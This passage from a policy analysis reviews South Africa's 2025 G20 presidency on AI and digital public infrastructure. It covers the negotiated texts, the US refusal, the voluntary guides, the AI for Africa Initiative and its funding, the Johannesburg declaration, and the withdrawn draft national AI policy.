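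Neither final statement mentions the concentration of power, though there are hints of the same worry. South Africa wanted DPI to reduce the risk of "vendor lock-in", where a government is so dependent on one supplier that it can't afford to switch. It also wanted shared pools of data to help small firms compete. These measures might make a ministry less dependent on one company, but they would do little about the few companies that own the most capable AI models. The issue note, South Africa's original plan for the group, had not raised the subject either, so the September negotiators did not remove it.

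The proposed fund fared slightly better. The statement lists "innovation funds" among the ways to pay for digital inclusion and supports specialised funds for start-ups in fields such as health and farming. No government promised money for any of them, and the statement does not mention the possible global fund for AI.

In Cape Town, members retreated from what they had agreed in Maceió about social media. In Maceió they had emphasised the need for digital platforms to be transparent and responsible, and acknowledged that economic incentives make misinformation worse, but neither point is in the Cape Town texts. The issue note's support for independent journalism became a line about the media's role in alerting the public to deepfakes. But the support for local-language AI was new, and the audit provision went further than the one in Maceió.

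The US was absent for the four days in which, by Research ICT Africa's account, much of this weakening took place. Other governments must therefore have done some of it, perhaps to win the Americans over or because they had objections of their own. South Africa ended up with a weaker text and without the endorsement that was meant to justify the compromise. It could in principle have restored its stronger language once the text was its own. Research ICT Africa says there was no opportunity to do so, and going back on wording that the other delegations had just accepted would have lost South Africa some of their goodwill.

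### How participants judged the result

Research ICT Africa called the outcome "bittersweet". It regretted the loss of wording on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the global South, but praised South African officials for getting so many delegations to agree. Its complaint is fair about impact assessments and data justice. It is less convincing about the result as a whole, because the organisation's own *Guidelines for access to data for researchers*, which it describes as human-rights-based, became an annex to the 29 September statement.

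Japan was more content. In the Digital Agency's *Result of the G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting in South Africa*, the Japanese government highlighted trust in data sharing and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together), and noted the statement's emphasis on data free flow with trust. Japan had promoted that principle since 2019 and argued for it again in Cape Town, so it was largely reporting its own success. It noted that the meetings had produced chair's statements, but did not say that anyone had wanted something else.

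The South Centre liked the Task Force statement for nearly the opposite reason. It welcomed the right to regulate as essential for fairness, transparency and accountability, and wanted the UN to keep a central role in governing AI. South Centre's *G20 Task Force* (2025), a short summary of its position, links that right to diverse knowledge systems and fair payment for data. Japan and the South Centre could both be pleased because the texts contain something for each without establishing which should prevail.

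The South Centre may also have been praising a slightly stronger draft than the published one. It supported recognizing the "equal participation of all nations" in shaping AI, but the published text has "meaningful participation". It also commended a passage on biases and inequalities that perpetuate "invisibility and discrimination", which is not in the published Task Force statement. If those phrases came from a late draft, someone was still softening the text late in the drafting.

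Malatsi gave the most favourable account. "We have shown that multilateral cooperation is not only possible, but powerful," he told the ministers on 29 September, adding that members had moved "beyond declarations of intent" to practical frameworks. He did not mention the United States or the missing declaration. He was speaking at the opening of the meeting, so the formal refusal may have come later, but his department had known the American position for a week.

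He had a point about the other members. Their delegations held very different views on data and regulation, yet they worked through a long text and accepted it while the largest AI power was absent and openly opposed to the exercise. "Powerful" is harder to defend, because the cooperation had not kept impact assessments in the text or produced any money, and one government's refusal left South Africa as the only country formally behind the result.

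## The tools and initiatives, and what became of them

South Africa published its voluntary guides and frameworks despite the American refusal, but other governments did not endorse them. An official in Jakarta or Brasília could have cited such an endorsement when asking a minister to try a guide or framework.

### The guides and frameworks

UNESCO and South Africa produced the Toolkit to Reduce Inequalities Connected to Artificial Intelligence. In 2025 South Africa told the ITU's council that the toolkit would address inequalities caused by poorly designed AI models or unrepresentative training data. Later descriptions were broader. On 29 September Malatsi called it a resource to help governments design inclusive policies and manage risks. A month later Nene (2025), a government communications official, wrote in *South Africa advocates for a digitally inclusive future through its G20 Presidency*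 that it also covered harmful content. Better training data does little about harmful content, because people can produce it with a model that works well. A government would need other measures, such as rules for platforms.

UNESCO's data governance toolkit is a separate document with a similar name. According to CADE's *New data governance toolkit launched to support inclusive and ethical digital transformation*, the toolkit's contributors included the GSMA and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. UNESCO planned to produce a G20 version and to start pilot projects in the last quarter of 2025.

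The guidelines on access to data for small firms and researchers, by Research ICT Africa and the University of Pretoria, cover data held by both the state and companies. They are voluntary, so they are likely to matter most for public data. For example, a start-up that wants to predict crop disease needs years of field records, which it can't afford to collect but an agriculture ministry or a large seed company may have. The ministry can decide to open its records, but the seed company would give up an advantage over its competitors by doing so, and the guidelines give it little reason to.

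Three more products deal with DPI. One of them, the framework for measuring its public value, addresses a budgeting problem. A digital identity system is expensive for the ministry that buys it, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as banks that can sign up customers more cheaply. In the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa presented the framework as a way to map the "potential effects" of such investments across industry and society. Malatsi said it helps evaluate their impact. A forecast made before a purchase is much weaker evidence than a measurement made afterwards, and officials who want the system have a motive to forecast generously. The ministers' meeting called for more work on the method.

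Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for integrated governance of DPI* lists seven organisations as authors: Research ICT Africa, the ITU, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the African Union Commission, the Digital Impact Alliance, University College London and the University of Cambridge. The organisations wanted to fill a gap in data governance left by the Indian and Brazilian presidencies' work on DPI. Their guidelines include advice on the powers, skills and coordination between departments that a government needs to run shared systems. The advice on coordination is useful because a payment system may involve the central bank, a telecoms regulator and a data protection authority, each able to delay the others. South Africa called the guidelines "flexible, non-prescriptive and voluntary", so a government can adopt the parts on coordination without those on privacy.

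The global call for DPI innovations collects examples instead of giving advice. South Africa launched it with the African Union, the ITU and UNDP, and Nene mentions digital identity, online health services and e-learning among its subjects. India's presidency had already set up a global repository of DPI practices. The ministers mention that repository in their statement but do not explain how the two collections would relate to each other.

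### Using one of the annexes

This guidance can be very general. For example, the five-paragraph annex on data governance in the G20 Task Force's closing statement summarises a workshop and refers readers to UNESCO's data governance toolkit and to a paper on data governance priorities by the African Union, the UN's digital office and Research ICT Africa.

A health ministry that wanted a telephone assistant to answer questions about pregnancy in Sesotho would first need recorded speech. The annex favours local, regional and multinational pools of data, with priority for local languages and culturally relevant training material. South Africa could share such a pool with Lesotho, where Sesotho is also an official language. The annex suggests public-private partnerships as one way to pay for it.

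The ministry then has to decide who else may use the recordings. According to the annex, sharing should comply with privacy law and give researchers and small companies a fair chance against larger companies. The annex also recognises a key role for data protection authorities and recommends rules that can adapt to newer problems, such as synthetic data, which an AI system generates, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision.

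By this point the ministry has a sensible list of subjects, but it still has to make most of the hard decisions. It would not know what to pay a speaker for an hour of recording, whether a partner company may keep a copy, or who should check the assistant's medical answers before a caller relies on them. National law, a contract or a more detailed guide would have to settle those points.

### The Technology Policy Assistance Facility

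UNESCO set up the facility under South Africa's presidency. The facility offers advice on AI policy based on research and other countries' experience, and countries outside the G20 can use it. Capital Ethiopia's *AI in Africa*, a reprinted UNESCO release, reports that UNESCO had already worked with 77 countries, 29 of them African, to put its AI ethics principles into national policy.

The facility exists in some form. ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* lists it among the specialised portals that a UN website on AI links to. A portal is cheap to maintain and can outlast a presidency, so it is one of the more durable products of the year. But the link does not show that any government has changed a policy because of the facility. A small ministry may need someone to help draft a law more than it needs another library of examples.

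### What the AI for Africa Initiative is

The African Union and South Africa's G20 presidency developed the AI for Africa Initiative as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. They held a conference on it in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, the day the Task Force ministers met. Some of its ideas were older, as the African Union had adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 with UNESCO's support. The South Centre (2025) told the conference that the initiative reinforced that strategy and the continent's rules on data and digital trade.

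Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chair of the African Union Commission, made the political case for the initiative. In her *Keynote Statement*, she said Africans were no longer willing just to consume AI made elsewhere. She wanted African countries to invest in computing power, treat their data as a strategic asset and turn knowledge into intellectual property that Africans own. She said sovereignty meant entering partnerships "from a position of strength", not isolation. She ended by asking for support for the initiative but did not name a sum.

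The initiative has four building blocks that depend on one another: computing power, talent and training, representative datasets, and infrastructure. A country with good data but no computing power may have to send the data abroad for others to use, and a country that trains engineers but gives them no computers to work on may lose them to other countries. Infrastructure is the slowest to build, and the leaders' declaration from Johannesburg reports that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity.

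The Task Force's statement relies on "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" to pay for all this. Willing governments can therefore start without waiting for the United States or anyone else, but donors choose what to support, and they may prefer to fund a research centre that carries their name rather than a decade of electricity bills for a data centre. Donors can also stop giving, which makes it difficult to build the "sovereign" capabilities that the statement promises.

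### The money that followed

Britain responded first, announcing two projects in support of the initiative on 1 October in the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. One is a £2.75 million alliance to test which AI tools bring benefits in Africa and Asia, with £1 million from the Foreign Office and the rest from partners. Such tests could prevent waste, because a ministry would learn whether a tutoring app improves children's reading before buying it for every school. Britain had probably planned the project before the conference, since the announcement came a day after it.

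The other project is a research hub on AI safety, security and peace at the University of Cape Town, supported by a British-Canadian programme. Its researchers plan to build tools that detect AI risks in several African languages. The hub would work on security risks, which Malatsi had largely left out of his G20 speeches, as well as on the languages he had emphasised. Neither project provides much computing power, the most expensive of the building blocks.

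UNESCO's *AI in Africa* (2025), released on the day of the conference, announced a plan to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff. This could do more for people's rights than another statement of principles, because judges who understand how an algorithm can discriminate are better placed to hear a complaint about one. But 20,000 people spread across more than fifty countries is a few hundred per country.

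Larger sums have been announced under other names. At the Johannesburg summit, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI in emerging economies (Werner, 2025, *UAE Announces $1 Billion ‘AI for Development’ Initiative at G20 Summit*). In October 2026, the African Development Bank and UNDP were moving their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" into delivery (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). The following month, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a $10 billion African fund for AI and other frontier technology (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). There is no clear sign that any of this money belongs to the G20 initiative.

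In September 2025, the South Centre described an "AI for Africa Fund" as still being explored. By late 2026, the initiative seems to have had no dedicated fund or permanent host. Without a host, contributions are hard to count, because nobody is responsible for deciding whether a project like Britain's would have happened anyway.

### What the leaders adopted in Johannesburg

The initiative gained political backing at the leaders' summit. Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) reported that every member except the United States and Argentina supported the declaration of 22 November. The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that advised the negotiators, explains how the hosts secured this support in *South Africa’s G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 23 extra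 hours of talks at the end. The declaration opens in the name of the leaders "who gathered in Johannesburg", which avoided the problem of the American absence, and Argentina had a chance to state its objections at the summit.

Ramburuth and colleagues call this adoption by consensus. That is a loose use of the word, since two members did not support the text, but the approach worked. An American representative had been at the ministers' meeting in September to refuse, but the United States boycotted the summit, which made it easier for South Africa to speak for everyone who came.

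The G20 (2025) leaders reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles and promised to work for international cooperation that includes the voices of developing countries. They listed what safe AI requires, including human oversight, privacy and attention to bias. They also recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation, "alongside other relevant existing fora".

The leaders welcomed the launch of the AI for Africa Initiative, which the Task Force had only "acknowledged", but they made a weaker commitment to its aims. The Task Force had said "we will promote" access to computing power, talent, data and infrastructure, while the leaders only encouraged the promotion of that access. They also only noted UNESCO's policy facility, which the Task Force had welcomed. Their paragraphs on AI and DPI mention none of the annexed guides.

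Ramburuth and colleagues judged the AI section "institutionally cautious and operationally weak". They approved of the place it gave the UN, because the countries that make the most AI products dominate AI governance, but they thought the reference to other forums weakened that place. They also complained that the leaders had dropped the previous year's wording on the digital divide and on including workers. The leaders repeated their commitment to bridging the digital divide later in the declaration, so that complaint holds only for the AI section. The loss of the wording on workers is more serious, because South Africa's digital programme had offered little to people whose jobs AI might replace.

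The institute counted 27 uses of "voluntary" in the declaration, compared with 8 in the 2024 Rio de Janeiro declaration and 30 in the 2023 New Delhi declaration. The rise since Rio fits the view that South Africa had to soften its text, but the New Delhi figure suggests that such caution is not new. Danny Bradlow, a professor whom Ramburuth and colleagues quote, called the whole document "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable".

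John Kirton, director of the G20 Research Group, put more of the responsibility on African governments. In TechCabal's *Africa at the centre*, he said that laws, oversight and public budgets would determine whether the continent kept the value of its data or went on exporting it "for free". He is right that governments can pass a data protection law or fund a regulator without waiting for the G20. Computing power is harder for them to fund alone, because a poor country that spends its own money on chips has less for clinics and schools. Neville Matjie, who runs Brand South Africa, the country's marketing agency, hoped technology companies would use the declaration to press their governments for action. TechCabal asked who would run the initiative and whether it would attract substantial funding, and both questions remained open a year later.

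### The G20 after South Africa

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. South Africa had created the AI Task Force for one year only, so continuing its work depended on a government that rejected global governance of AI. The G20 leaders at the Johannesburg summit did not give future presidencies a specific task on AI for Africa. South Africa secured more for the finance track's Africa Engagement Framework, which runs to 2030. It offered to support that framework for its full term with dedicated resources and yearly updates. A similar offer for the AI initiative would have made at least one country responsible for looking after it.

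Finance ministers and central bank governors continued to meet under the American presidency. GRIP (2026) reported that their second meeting of the year ended on 1 September in Asheville, North Carolina, with a chair's statement that covered digital assets and other subjects. The next chance for AI for Africa may come in 2027, when Britain is due to take the chair, according to IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity equality sustainability for inclusive growth* (2025). Britain has already linked its own projects to the initiative.

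### The national AI policy

At home, Malatsi withdrew the draft national AI policy over its hallucinations, Daily Maverick reported on 27 April 2026. The failure was especially awkward because his G20 presidency had created a facility to help governments write such policies. The replacement is due before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027. In September, according to Schutters, Malatsi said his side had been "very, very robust in the feedback to the department" since the first draft. That may be true, but feedback on a policy's substance will not catch invented material unless somebody also checks the sources. In November, with the redrafting under way, he joined Ramaphosa's delegation to Silicon Valley (Patel, 2026, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*). There, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, said the government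 was still discussing whether it needed guidelines or a policy framework (SAnews, 2026, *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes*).
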